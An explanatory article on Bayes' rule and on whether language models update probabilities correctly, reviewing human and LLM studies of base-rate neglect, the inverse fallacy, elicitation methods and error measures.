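# Do Language Models Update Probabilities Correctly? Bayesian Reasoning and Its Errors in AI

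## What is a Bayesian update, and what counts as getting one right?

Bayesian updating means revising a probability when new evidence comes in. Thomas Bayes and, independently, Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the rule for it in the eighteenth century. Statisticians, doctors and forecasters use it when evidence is uncertain, as with a medical test that sometimes gives the wrong result or a witness who may have misjudged the colour of a car. People now put such questions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A language model learns from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Nobody builds Bayes' rule into it, so we need experiments to find out whether its probabilities follow the rule.

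### The rule and the mammogram problem

Write H for a hypothesis and E for a piece of evidence. Bayes' rule is then:

P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the evidence. A prior taken from how common something is in a population is a base rate. P(E|H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(H|E) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis once the evidence is known. The divisor P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, whether or not the hypothesis is true. The term "likelihood" can mislead because in everyday English it just means probability, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* calls the technical usage "unfortunate, but now unavoidable".

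The standard illustration is a problem about mammograms, which *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) adapted from earlier work on doctors. A woman of forty goes for routine screening. The probability that she has breast cancer is 1%. If she has it, the probability of a positive mammogram is 80% (the true-positive rate). If she does not, the probability is 9.6% (the false-positive rate). Her mammogram is positive. How probable is it that she has cancer?

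The probability of having cancer and testing positive is 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008. The probability of not having cancer and testing positive is 0.99 × 0.096 = 0.095. The posterior is the share of positive results that come from women with cancer, 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.095), or 7.8%. Most positive results come from healthy women because they outnumber women with cancer 99 to 1.

The same calculation is shorter in odds, where a probability p becomes p/(1−p):

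posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false, here 0.80/0.096, or about 8.3. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99 by this ratio gives posterior odds of 8.3 to 99, which is a probability of 7.8%, as before.

Someone who ignores the base rate treats cancer and no cancer as equally probable before the test, so the prior odds become 1 to 1, the posterior odds 8.3 to 1, and the answer 89%. This error is called base-rate neglect, and it can be partial, since a person may give the prior some weight but too little. Someone who mistakes the likelihood for the posterior answers 80%, which is the proportion of women with cancer who test positive. This error is called likelihood-posterior confusion, or the inverse fallacy.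 The two answers are close, which makes it hard to tell the errors apart using the mammogram problem. With a false-positive rate of 40%, neglecting the base rate would give 67%, while confusing the likelihood with the posterior would still give 80%.

Taking the logarithm of the odds turns the multiplication into addition. Measured in bits (base-2 logarithms), the woman's log-odds start at −6.63, the positive mammogram adds 3.06, and she ends at −3.57. A second positive result would add another 3.06 and bring her to about 41%, provided the two tests err independently. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explainer, recommends log-odds mainly because they make the strength of evidence easier to grasp. A positive mammogram adds 3.06 bits whatever the prior, though in percentage points it moves a 1% prior by about 7 and a 50% prior by 39. The scale also spreads out probabilities near 0 and 1. Going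 from 99% to 99.9% takes 3.3 bits, slightly more than the mammogram adds.

### How people do

For half a century, researchers have disputed how well people solve such problems. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) told 85 people that a set of personality sketches described 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told 86 others that it described 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups read the same five sketches. Half of each group estimated the probability that each man was an engineer, and the other half estimated the probability that he was a lawyer. Kahneman and Tversky converted all the answers to probabilities of "engineer" and pooled them. The design does not require knowing how strongly details such as a fondness for carpentry and mathematical puzzles point to engineering, because each sketch has the same likelihood ratio for both groups. That ratio cancels out,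 so the posterior odds should differ between the groups by a factor of (70/30)/(30/70), or 5.44. If the group told there were 30 engineers gives a sketch a 50% probability of describing an engineer, the other group should give it about 84%. The actual averages were 50% and 55%.

People understood the base rates. When they were asked, after the five sketches, about a man they knew nothing about, the two groups correctly answered 30% and 70%. But one of the sketches, of a man called "Dick", was deliberately written to give no hint of his profession, and people who read it still disregarded the base rates, with a median answer of 50% in both groups.

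Doctors did no better. *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine* (Eddy, 1982) studied how physicians use a mammogram when deciding whether to biopsy a breast mass. According to Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 95 out of 100 of them put the probability of cancer between 70% and 80%, when it was under 8%. Confusing the likelihood with the posterior fits this range at least as well as base-rate neglect does, though writers often cite the result as the classic case of the latter. The range also fits a cruder procedure, subtracting the false-positive rate from the true-positive rate, which gives 70.4%, so we can't tell from an answer alone which mistake produced it.

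For that reason, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage had their participants, sixty students in Salzburg who did not know Bayes' theorem, write down their working. They counted an answer as Bayesian only if both the number and the method were right. When the fifteen problems used percentages in the usual form, 69 of the 433 answers (16%) were Bayesian, and 67 just repeated the likelihood. Another 39 gave the prior multiplied by the likelihood, which is 0.8% in the mammogram problem. This calculation takes account of the base rate but leaves out the false positives.

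Bayesian answers rose to 46% when Gigerenzer and Hoffrage restated the percentages as natural frequencies, which are plain counts of cases as a person might meet them. This was the experiment's main result. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive; of the 990 without cancer, 95 test positive. The probability that a woman who tests positive has cancer is therefore 8 / (8 + 95). This takes only one addition and one division, and the base rate needs no separate step because the counts already include it. In a later study with physicians, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) saw the share of answers near the correct one on the mammogram problem rise from 8% to 46%, which still left more than half wrong.

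More recent work suggests that people may not have one typical way of handling base rates. Stengard, Juslin and colleagues (2022), in *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect*, pointed out that nearly all the earlier evidence came from problems with very low base rates and very accurate tests. They tested a much wider range of numbers and modelled each participant separately. They still found base-rate neglect, but participants fell into two groups, one that ignored the base rate almost entirely and one that took almost full account of it.

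Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use Statistics*, also found that answers cluster around a few values, and that wording affects which of these values people choose. Their problem had a base rate of 25%, a signal that was right 80% of the time and a correct answer of 57%. When the problem was about coloured balls drawn from urns, many people answered 25%, 80% or 50%. The mean was 52%, which was close to the correct answer but described almost nobody's response. When the same numbers appeared in a story about a witness to a taxicab accident, many more people answered around 80%. A language model's average answer could likewise be close to the correct posterior even if none of its individual answers are, and good performance on urn problems is weak evidence of good performance on taxicab problems.

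### Correct, coherent or accurate

A model's update can be right in three different senses, and a model may succeed in one while failing in another.

One way to get an update right is to match a known posterior. The mammogram problem supplies every number needed, so it has one correct answer, which a short program can compute. Researchers call such a program a Bayesian oracle. With one, they can generate thousands of problems and score each reply exactly. But questions outside textbooks rarely come with numbers such as a false-positive rate.

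A model can also be judged on coherence, meaning whether its probabilities are consistent with one another. A researcher asks the model for its prior, likelihoods and posterior, then checks whether the posterior follows from the rest. The researcher doesn't need to know the true answer to do this. Coherence covers more than Bayes' rule. For example, it is incoherent to rate "A and B" as more probable than A alone, as many people do in psychology's well-known Linda problem. Philosophers defend coherence as a requirement of rationality by pointing out that someone with incoherent probabilities will accept a set of bets, called a "Dutch book", that loses money whatever happens.

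Finally, the probabilities can match what happens. A model is calibrated if, over a large number of events to which it gives a 70% probability, about 70% occur, and likewise at other levels. But someone who assigns the 1% base rate to every woman at the screening clinic is also perfectly calibrated, and this doesn't help decide whom to examine further. An accurate forecaster must also give higher probabilities to the cases that turn out positive than to those that do not.

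Suppose a model answers the mammogram question from its own knowledge, giving a prior of 20%, a true-positive rate of 80%, a false-positive rate of 9.6% and a posterior of 68%. The model is coherent because these four numbers satisfy Bayes' rule, but its posterior is badly wrong. Only 1% of the women have cancer, and fewer than 8 in 100 of those who test positive have it. Another model gives a prior of 1%, the same two test rates and a posterior of 30%. That model is incoherent, since its own figures imply 7.8%, but a patient would be better off relying on its answer because 30% is closer to the true figure.

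When no correct posterior exists, a researcher may have to settle for checking the direction of the update. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gives the example of someone who infers rain from wet ground and passers-by with umbrellas, then hears of a water-splashing festival nearby. The inference should weaken, but no one can say by how much. Jhang tested 15 model configurations, including gpt-6.1-sol, claude-sonnet-5.5, gemini-3.8-flash and the small open models Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, on everyday items for which human annotators had marked only whether a new sentence strengthens or weakens a conclusion. On average, every configuration moved in the right direction, by between 16 and 29 points. These data can't show whether shifts of that size were correct, and Jhang doesn't claim that they do. One way around this problem is to vary a known prior while holding the evidence fixed, as in Kahneman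 and Tversky's design.

### Measuring the size of an error

How large a probability error seems depends on how it is measured. Researchers can compare the log-odds of the answer with those of the correct posterior, and the difference is the amount of evidence miscounted. For the answer of 89%, the difference is 6.63 bits, which is the size of the prior log-odds that the answer left out.

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they are identical. Computing it means dividing each outcome's correct probability by the model's probability, taking the logarithm of each result, and averaging these logarithms using the correct probabilities as weights. It penalises false certainty heavily, and is infinite if the model gives zero probability to something that can happen.

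The Brier score can be calculated from forecasts and outcomes without knowing the correct posterior. It is the mean squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, and lower is better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The table shows all three measures for the women with positive mammograms.

| Answer | How it arises | Gap in log-odds (bits) | KL divergence (bits) | Expected Brier score |
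|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8% | Bayes' rule | 0 | 0 | 0.072 |
| 0.8% | Prior × likelihood, false positives forgotten | 3.4 | 0.16 | 0.076 |
| 50% | A shrug | 3.6 | 0.61 | 0.250 |
| 80% | Likelihood taken for the posterior | 5.6 | 1.8 | 0.593 |
| 89% | Base rate ignored | 6.6 | 2.6 | 0.736 |

Both classic errors score far worse than answering 50% on every measure. The answer in the 0.8% row is ten times too low, and in log-odds it is nearly as bad as answering 50%, but the error barely affects the Brier score. Studies of rare events that report only Brier scores can miss errors of this kind.

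### Getting a probability out of a model

Testing whether a model updates correctly requires finding out what probabilities it assigns. The simplest way is to ask the model to state a number. Another is to use the probabilities it computes when producing text. A language model produces text in small units called tokens, usually words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. A researcher can ask a yes-or-no question and read off the probability the model gives to "yes". A probability obtained in either way is called an elicited probability.

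A model's stated confidence and its token probabilities can disagree. Steyvers and Peters, in a review summarised by *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), found that confidence stated in words is less reliable and more prone to overconfidence than confidence recovered from token probabilities. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) gives a reason to doubt any general ranking of the two. Kim and Kang tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (versions of Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Ministral 3) on four sets of quiz questions. They fixed each model's answer and stated confidence, and varied only the text before the answer when they read its token probability. The average token-probability score was 0.149 when the answers followed the bare question, and 0.732 when the same answers followed the prompt that had originally asked for a guess and a confidence.

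Kim and Kang scored both kinds of confidence by expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. In 8 of the 20 pairings of model and question set, changing the preceding text reversed which kind looked better calibrated. The effect of the text also appeared in models of up to 72 billion parameters. Kim and Kang measured confidence in quiz answers, not posteriors, but a token probability used as a prior or a likelihood depends on its preceding text in the same way.

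When asked to state a single probability, models tend to answer near 0 or 100%, and a model that puts its prior at 100% can't go higher when supporting evidence arrives. Jhang therefore also asked for five estimates with weights and averaged them. Extreme answers became less common in all 15 configurations, but the measured update also changed, by between -13.7 and +0.5 points. The form of the question can therefore be part of the reason a model appears to update too little or too much.

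It also matters whether the model works the problem out before answering. A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. On the mammogram problem, it would include the two products, their sum and the division. A model predicts each token from all the text before it, including its own, so it can use these written steps to produce the final figure, which a model made to answer at once cannot do. A reasoning model is one whose developers have trained it to produce a long chain of thought before it answers. However, written reasoning makes token probabilities harder to interpret. Once a model has written that the answer is about 8%, it will give the token "8" a probability close to 1 in the final line. That is the probability that "8" comes next in the text, not the probability that the woman has cancer.

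## Do language models neglect base rates?

Language models neglect base rates in some kinds of problem and not in others, depending mostly on how much of the calculation the problem sets out. The fullest evidence comes from *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Li and Rui, 2024), which reports three tests run in July and August 2024. The best models at the time applied Bayes' rule when a question supplied every number. When it supplied only a base rate and a description of a person, they mostly judged by resemblance, and they did no better when they had to recall the base rate themselves.

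Models released in 2026 also do well when a problem gives them every number they need. Nobody appears to have given them Li and Rui's harder tests, so the failures described below are those of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and other models that have since been replaced.

### When the problem supplies every number

Li and Rui gave fifteen models sixteen questions, most of them adapted from classic psychology experiments. In one of several base-rate problems, someone attacks a person from behind at night. In the city, 15% of people are 185 cm or taller. A witness who judges height correctly 80% of the time says the attacker was tall. The correct posterior is 0.15 × 0.80 / (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20), or 41%.

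Li and Rui classed five models as state of the art: GPT-4o, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large. On average, these models gave an answer between 40% and 43% in 96% of attempts. Li and Rui put the figure for people at under 35%. Six small or older models averaged 11%, and GPT-3.5 scored 2%. The best models fell to 75% on a version with two base rates, in which tall and short people were equally common in the population but only 15% of such attackers were tall. This version uses the same arithmetic, but the solver has to work out which base rate applies.

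The best evidence on 2026 models comes from *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026). Jhang wrote 24 new scenarios and gave each one base rates of 1%, 10% and 30%. In half of the problems, the evidence was a check that catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, so the correct answers are 8%, 50% and 79%. Jhang tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3.8 Flash, running Gemini at both a low and a high reasoning setting.

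Jhang measured how much weight each model gave the base rate by converting base rates and answers to log-odds and fitting a line through them. A slope of 1 means the answer's log-odds rise as much as the base rate's, so the model gives the base rate its full weight, while a slope of 0 means the model ignores it. A model can have a slope of 1 and still misjudge the evidence, so Jhang also measured how far the answers were from the correct posteriors. All six configurations had slopes close to 1 and small errors. Jhang dropped the planned significance tests for this experiment because scores in a trial round were already nearly perfect.

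That result depends on the conditions. In a follow-up, Jhang put the numbers into eight prose stories and tested four models with their reasoning switched off. When asked for a single estimate, Gemma 4 26B missed the correct posterior by an average of 11 percentage points, GPT-4o mini by 16, Nemotron 3.5 Super by 24 and Qwen3-8B by 26. On the same stories, the reasoning model gpt-oss-120b was off by less than half a point.

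The answer format may have caused some of the difficulty, since Jhang also asked for estimates on unusual scales such as 0 to 7 or 0 to 23. But Qwen3-8B did worst on the ordinary scale of 0 to 100, where its single estimates were off by 37 points. Across all the ways Jhang asked for an answer on that scale, 14 of its 32 replies roughly repeated one of the three percentages in the story. Jhang reported average errors for the stories, not slopes, so we can't tell how much of the error was base-rate neglect. The follow-up did not include GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash.

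### When the problem supplies only a base rate

In Li and Rui's second test, the model had to judge the strength of the evidence itself. The test followed the design of Kahneman and Tversky's experiment with engineers and lawyers. The prompt described a study in which psychologists interviewed 100 successful professors and wrote a description of each. In one version, 75 of the professors were computer scientists and 25 worked in the humanities. In the other, the numbers were reversed. The model read a description of a man called Jason, picked at random from the 100, and gave the probability that he was a computer scientist.

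Li and Rui wrote three descriptions of Jason. One is uninformative and mentions only that he is 30, married, able, motivated and well liked. Another is a stereotype of a computer scientist, who is careful and enjoys coding and mathematical puzzles. The third is a stereotype of a humanities professor, who is imaginative, emotional and not very technical.

No one knows the correct answer for any of these descriptions, but we can check the two versions of the prompt against each other, as with Kahneman and Tversky's two groups. Write D for the likelihood ratio of the description. With 75 computer scientists the prior odds are 75 to 25, or 3. With 25 they are 1/3. Then:

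posterior odds with 75 computer scientists = 3 × D

posterior odds with 25 computer scientists = 1/3 × D

Dividing one by the other cancels D, so the ratio must be 3 / (1/3) = 9 whether the description is a strong clue or no clue at all. A model that ignores the base rate gives the same answer both times, so its ratio is 1.

Li and Rui asked each question many times and averaged the answers. The table gives the ratios they found.

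| | Uninformative description | Computer-science stereotype | Humanities stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4 | 9 | 1.18 | 1.02 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8.86 | 1.68 | 1.29 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.36 | 2.58 | 1.28 |
| Mistral Large | 3 | 1.62 | 1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 9 | 1.52 | 1.6 |
| People (correct ratio 5.44) | 2.25 | 2.02 | 1.99 |

Four of the six models had an odds ratio at or close to 9 for the uninformative description, and none was near 9 for the stereotypes. GPT-4o gave a 74% probability that the person in the computer-science stereotype was a computer scientist when the group contained 25 computer scientists, and 78% when it contained 75. An answer of 74% in the first case implies 96% in the second, and 78% in the second implies 28% in the first.

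The good scores on the uninformative description don't show that the models could combine a base rate with other evidence. When a description gives no information about a man's profession, the correct answer is the base rate itself, so a model can reach a ratio of 9 by repeating the 75% or 25% in the prompt. GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B gave exactly those answers. These models therefore treated the base rate as relevant, as Kahneman and Tversky's participants did when asked about a man they knew nothing about.

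People's ratios can't be compared directly with the models' because the correct ratio in the human experiments was 5.44. Jhang's slope adjusts for this. With two base rates, it equals the logarithm of the observed ratio divided by the logarithm of the correct one. For the stereotypes, the slope is about 0.4 for people and between 0 and 0.43 for the models. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro, on the computer-science stereotype, gave the base rate as much weight as people did. However, the human figure combines Kahneman and Tversky's experiment with later replications. The original experiment's averages of 50% and 55% give a slope of only 0.12, which is within the models' range.

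GPT-4o stopped making the error when Li and Rui changed one word of the prompt, asking the model to "compute" its probability instead of "indicate" it. It then worked through Bayes' rule step by step and answered 95% and 67% for the computer-science stereotype, a ratio of about 10. The ratio for the humanities stereotype was 8.5. GPT-4o had to make up the likelihoods, but it made up nearly the same ones each time, since 95% and 67% both imply that the description is about six times as probable for a computer scientist. Asking for the "posterior" instead of the "probability" also worked. GPT-4o could therefore do the calculation, but did not start it unless the wording called for it. Reasoning models write out such working without being told to, so they may well pass the Jason test, though this is a guess until someone runs it.

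Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, got much better results from some of the same models. They asked twelve models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families, released between 2022 and 2024, ten questions about beliefs. They asked each question 100 times and sorted the answers into rational ones, typical human errors and others. Newer and larger models gave rational answers more often. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two of the ten questions, the newer but small Gemini 1.5 Flash to five, and the newer and larger Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten. Across the four families, the newer large models were about 41 percentage points more likely to answer rationally than the older ones, and large models were about 24 points more likely to do so than small ones of the same generation.

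One of the ten questions tested base-rate neglect. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B gave a rational answer every time. Claude 3 Opus never did, though only a tenth of its answers contained the mistake people usually make.

The three models with perfect scores are among those that largely ignored the base rate in the Jason test. Two differences between the prompts could explain this. First, Li and Rui used new descriptions, while Bini and colleagues used Kahneman and Tversky's 1973 description of a man called Jack, which may have appeared many times in the models' training data. Second, Li and Rui showed one base rate at a time, while Bini and colleagues put both into one prompt, as Scenario A and Scenario B. That prompt told the model to treat the scenarios separately, but the model could refer to its first answer when writing the second, and only the numbers of engineers and lawyers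 differed between the scenarios. Written reasoning is unlikely to explain the difference, because Bini and colleagues' answer template put the probability before the explanation.

A user who asks a chatbot about one person or company normally gives it at most one base rate and no contrasting scenario. The Jason test is closer to that situation.

### When models must recall the base rate

In their third test, Li and Rui used a prompt with no numbers. They described a man called Adam and asked how probable it was that he was a graduate student in agricultural and veterinary science, in business administration or in computer science. Agricultural and veterinary science is by far the smallest of these fields, and Li and Rui wrote the description to fit it best. In separate questions, they also asked the models for each field's base rate, the likelihoods and Adam's similarity to a student in the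 field. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large.

When asked only about agricultural and veterinary science, GPT-4o gave the field a base rate of 2%. It gave Adam's description a probability of 81% for a student in the field and 75% for a student outside it, which makes the description very weak evidence. Bayes' rule gives a posterior of 2.2% from these numbers, but GPT-4o answered 44%. The description would have to be about 38 times as probable for students in the field as for others to raise a 2% prior to 44%.

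All five models showed the same pattern. The correlation between their posteriors and their similarity ratings was between 0.90 and 0.98, while the correlation between their posteriors and their base rates was between −0.88 and −0.95. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, since they come from twelve questions about three fields and one description. The individual answers are better evidence, and they show that the models' probabilities are incoherent. For GPT-4o, the 2%, the two likelihoods and the 44% can't all be right. We don't know the true likelihood ratio for Adam's description, so the 44% may have been reasonable and the likelihoods wrong, especially as it is strange to have to estimate likelihoods for a whole paragraph about a person.

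Better wording did not fix GPT-4o's error this time. Li and Rui tried four prompts, each emphasizing Bayes' rule more than the one before, and GPT-4o still judged by resemblance with the first three. With the fourth, it worked through the rule, and its posteriors for agricultural and veterinary science fell to between 26% and 42%. It used the correct formula, but with base rates of 10% to 30% for a field that it had put at 2% to 4% when asked directly. The fix, which Li and Rui recommend, is to look up the base rate and put it in the prompt.

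Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, also had models supply all the numbers, but reached a more favourable conclusion. They repeated on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet experiments that Cao and colleagues had run on people in 2019. The model was told that a man and a woman work at the same hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. It estimated the probability that the man was the doctor, then learned that the man (or, in other sessions, the woman) had recently performed surgery, and gave a new estimate. It also estimated what percentage of doctors and of nurses of that person's sex perform surgery, which let Vitali and Banaji calculate the posterior implied by the model's own numbers. Each model did this 420 times, and its posteriors were close to the implied ones.

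This is weak evidence that the models used base rates properly. In at least 99% of sessions, they estimated that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery. If nurses never operate, whoever operated is the doctor, and the correct posterior is 100% whatever the prior was. A model that ignored its prior would have scored just as well. People mostly allowed that a few nurses take part in surgery, so their priors did affect the correct posterior.

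The order of the questions made a large difference. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave its likelihoods first, all 210 of its posteriors were 100%. When it gave them last, its median posterior was 95%, but it then said that no nurses perform surgery, which is inconsistent with any doubt about who the doctor is. Having already written a likelihood of zero can affect the model's posterior in a way that leaving it unstated can't. Vitali and Banaji measured the effect of order on a scale where 0 means that it makes no difference and 1 means that the two sets of answers don't overlap. The effect was 0.74 for Claude, 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.33 for people.

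The "hypocrisy" in the title refers to a further experiment. Each model estimated probabilities for a pilot and a flight attendant, again relying on the base rates of men and women in the two jobs. After some unrelated questions, it read about a man and a woman who had both performed surgery, and about a "Person X" who said that the man was more likely to be a doctor. The model rated this statement from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence. People gave median ratings of 3 to 4, while GPT-4o's median was 2 on all four scales and Claude's was 1. Vitali and Banaji conclude that the models, even more than people, condemn others for reasoning they have just used themselves.

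The ratings may, however, have been consistent with the models' own probabilities, at least for accuracy. In the earlier experiment, both models nearly always answered that nurses never perform surgery. If that is right, a man and a woman who have both operated are both certainly doctors, so "equally likely" is the Bayesian answer and Person X is wrong. This defence is weaker for a pilot study in which Person X made the same kind of claim about people who had carved a pig, put out a fire or poured concrete. People outside the relevant trades sometimes do these things, so the base rates should affect the answer, yet both models still rated Person X well below the midpoint. Nobody appears to have repeated the tests of order effects or the ratings on models newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025.

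### A conjecture about training

Li and Rui suggest a reason why the same model would apply Bayes' rule to one problem and judge by resemblance in another. Developers usually give a chat model some preference training, in which people compare pairs of responses and a separate "reward model" learns to predict which one they prefer. For a prompt x, the reward model gives a score r to the chosen response y_c and to the rejected response y_r, and its training minimises the quantity

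L = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

where σ is a function that turns the difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. L gets smaller as the chosen response pulls ahead. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores.

The formula compares one chosen response with one rejected response and has no term for how common either kind is. Li and Rui argue that this kind of training makes a model very sensitive to features that distinguish categories, and insensitive to frequencies. Judging Jason by his love of coding would be an example. They attribute the ability to apply Bayes' rule to the many worked math problems in the training data, and argue that a model uses it only when a prompt looks like one of those problems.

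The idea about mathematics problems fits the effect of the word "compute". The idea about preference training is untested, and Li and Rui present it as a conjecture. All of their models had already been through preference training, so they couldn't compare results before and after it. It also isn't obvious why neglecting the frequency of responses in training pairs should lead to neglecting the frequency of professions in a prompt. Models could pick up the same error without preference training, because they learn from human writing and people judge by resemblance too. Running the Jason test on an open model before and after preference training would be a fairly inexpensive way to find out whether that training contributes to the error.

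Bini and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with a simple version of the conjecture. Every model they tested had gone through preference training, yet the newer and larger ones were more rational about beliefs. Those same models were less rational on questions about preferences, such as choices between gambles, and Bini and colleagues suspect that preference training contributed to this. They attribute the improvement on beliefs to more training data and greater computing capacity. They didn't test either explanation.

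### Textbook problems and recall

If models apply Bayes' rule mainly to problems that look like textbook exercises, some of their success may come from having seen many of them. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes between having seen the test questions, which lets a model answer from memory, and having seen many questions of the same type. A model that has seen three school mathematics problems may have to reason through a fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 may need to do little more than complete a familiar pattern.

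Researchers can check whether a model is recalling answers by rewording the questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) did this with six models, including DeepSeek-R1, on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. Most models did worse the further the wording was from the published version. In law and ethics, average accuracy fell by 20 percentage points when the questions referred to their subject only indirectly. Indirect questions may also be harder to answer, so lost recall may not explain the whole drop. MMLU also doesn't test base-rate neglect, and there still seems to be no study of this kind that does.

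The base-rate experiments provide some indirect evidence. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B succeeded with Jack, whose description has been in print for fifty years, and failed with Jason, whose description was new. Recall would explain that pattern, but so would the different ways the two prompts presented the base rates. Jhang's scenarios were also new, so the 2026 models are unlikely to have memorised the answers, although the type of problem was very familiar.

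Li and Rui's night attacker question is a lightly altered version of Tversky and Kahneman's taxicab problem. It replaces the taxicabs with tall and short people but keeps the figures of 85%, 15% and 80%, so the answer is still 41%. Another question in the same test is more revealing, apparently by accident. It adds a second witness, who is right 70% of the time and says that the attacker was short. If the witnesses err independently, the posterior odds are 15/85 × 80/20 × 30/70, which gives a 23% probability that the attacker was tall, but Li and Rui's answer key still has 41%.

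The low scores on this question therefore don't count against the models, because the replies that matched the answer key appear to be wrong. Across the five best models, 39% of replies matched the key, and for Gemini 1.5 Pro the figure was 82%. These replies gave the answer to the well-known problem with one witness, either from memory or because the model left the second witness out of its calculation. Jhang's scenarios don't test for this mistake, since each has one base rate, one detection rate and one false-alarm rate. The near-perfect scores of GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on those scenarios don't show how they would do on a problem that only looks like the familiar one.

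## Do models mistake the probability of the evidence for the probability of the hypothesis?

Current models do not make this mistake when a problem supplies every number. On Jhang's problems with a check that caught 90% of true cases, a model that made it would have answered 90% at every base rate. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were instead nearly always close to the correct answer. There is very little evidence about other kinds of question, partly because researchers have rarely used problems where this mistake and base-rate neglect lead to different answers.

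Psychologists have long known that people make this mistake. *The inverse fallacy and quantum formalism* (2007) lists half a dozen names for it and cites experiments in which people's median posterior almost equalled the likelihood given in the problem. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, a study of doctors' reasoning, describes this mistake and base-rate neglect as the two most prominent errors and calls them "intertwined".

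### Changing one number at a time

We can separate the errors by changing the numbers in a problem and seeing which changes affect the answer. *Measuring people's covariational reasoning in Bayesian situations* examines how well people understand such changes, using the example of a breathalyser. Suppose 10% of drivers are under the influence of alcohol, and the device gives a positive result for 90% of them and for 50% of sober drivers. The correct probability that a driver who tests positive is under the influence is 17%.

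Someone who ignores the base rate compares only the two test rates and answers 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or 64%, while someone who repeats P(E|H) answers 90%. People can also make the second mistake with the false-positive rate, reasoning that because half of sober drivers test positive, there is a 50% chance that this driver is sober. Lawyers call this the prosecutor's fallacy.

| | Correct | Base rate ignored | P(E\|H) repeated | Prosecutor's fallacy |
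|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 17% | 64% | 90% | 50% |
| Base rate raised to 30% | 44% | 64% | 90% | 50% |
| True-positive rate cut to 60% | 12% | 55% | 60% | 50% |
| False-positive rate cut to 20% | 33% | 82% | 90% | 80% |

None of the three wrong answers depends on the base rate. Changing the false-positive rate distinguishes the two main errors. Lowering it raises the answer from base-rate neglect from 64% to 82%, while the answer that repeats the likelihood stays at 90%. The answer from the prosecutor's fallacy also changes with the false-positive rate, but not with the true-positive rate.

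How much the answer changes also matters. Subtracting one test rate from the other, as some of Eddy's doctors may have done, gives an answer that depends on the same two numbers as the answer produced by base-rate neglect. A person or model that gives the base rate some weight, but too little, will also change their answer slightly in the second row.

Many of the standard problems can't be used to tell the three errors apart, because all three give the same answer when the true-positive and false-positive rates add up to 100%. The taxicab witness is right 80% of the time whichever colour the cab was, so the rates are 80% and 20%, and each error gives 80%. The same is true of Li and Rui's question about the attacker at night. It is also true of Jhang's check, with rates of 90% and 10%, but it doesn't matter there because the 2026 models answered correctly.

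### Disease before and after a test

Medicine has the most data. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, asked 553 practitioners in the United States how probable a disease was before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. The practitioners overestimated the probability throughout. Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, gave GPT-4 the same five cases 100 times each.

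One case was a plain statistics question about a hypothetical test, in which the correct probability after a positive result was 2%. GPT-4's median answer was 2%, with almost no variation, while the clinicians' median was 95%. In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, 414 doctors in Istanbul also put it at 95%.

That 95% is probably not likelihood-posterior confusion, because repeating the likelihood would give 100%. The correct probability after a negative result was zero, so the test must catch everyone who has the disease. In the classic version of this question, 1 person in 1,000 has the disease and 5% of healthy people test positive, which also leads to 2%. With those numbers, ignoring the base rate and committing the prosecutor's fallacy both give 95%.

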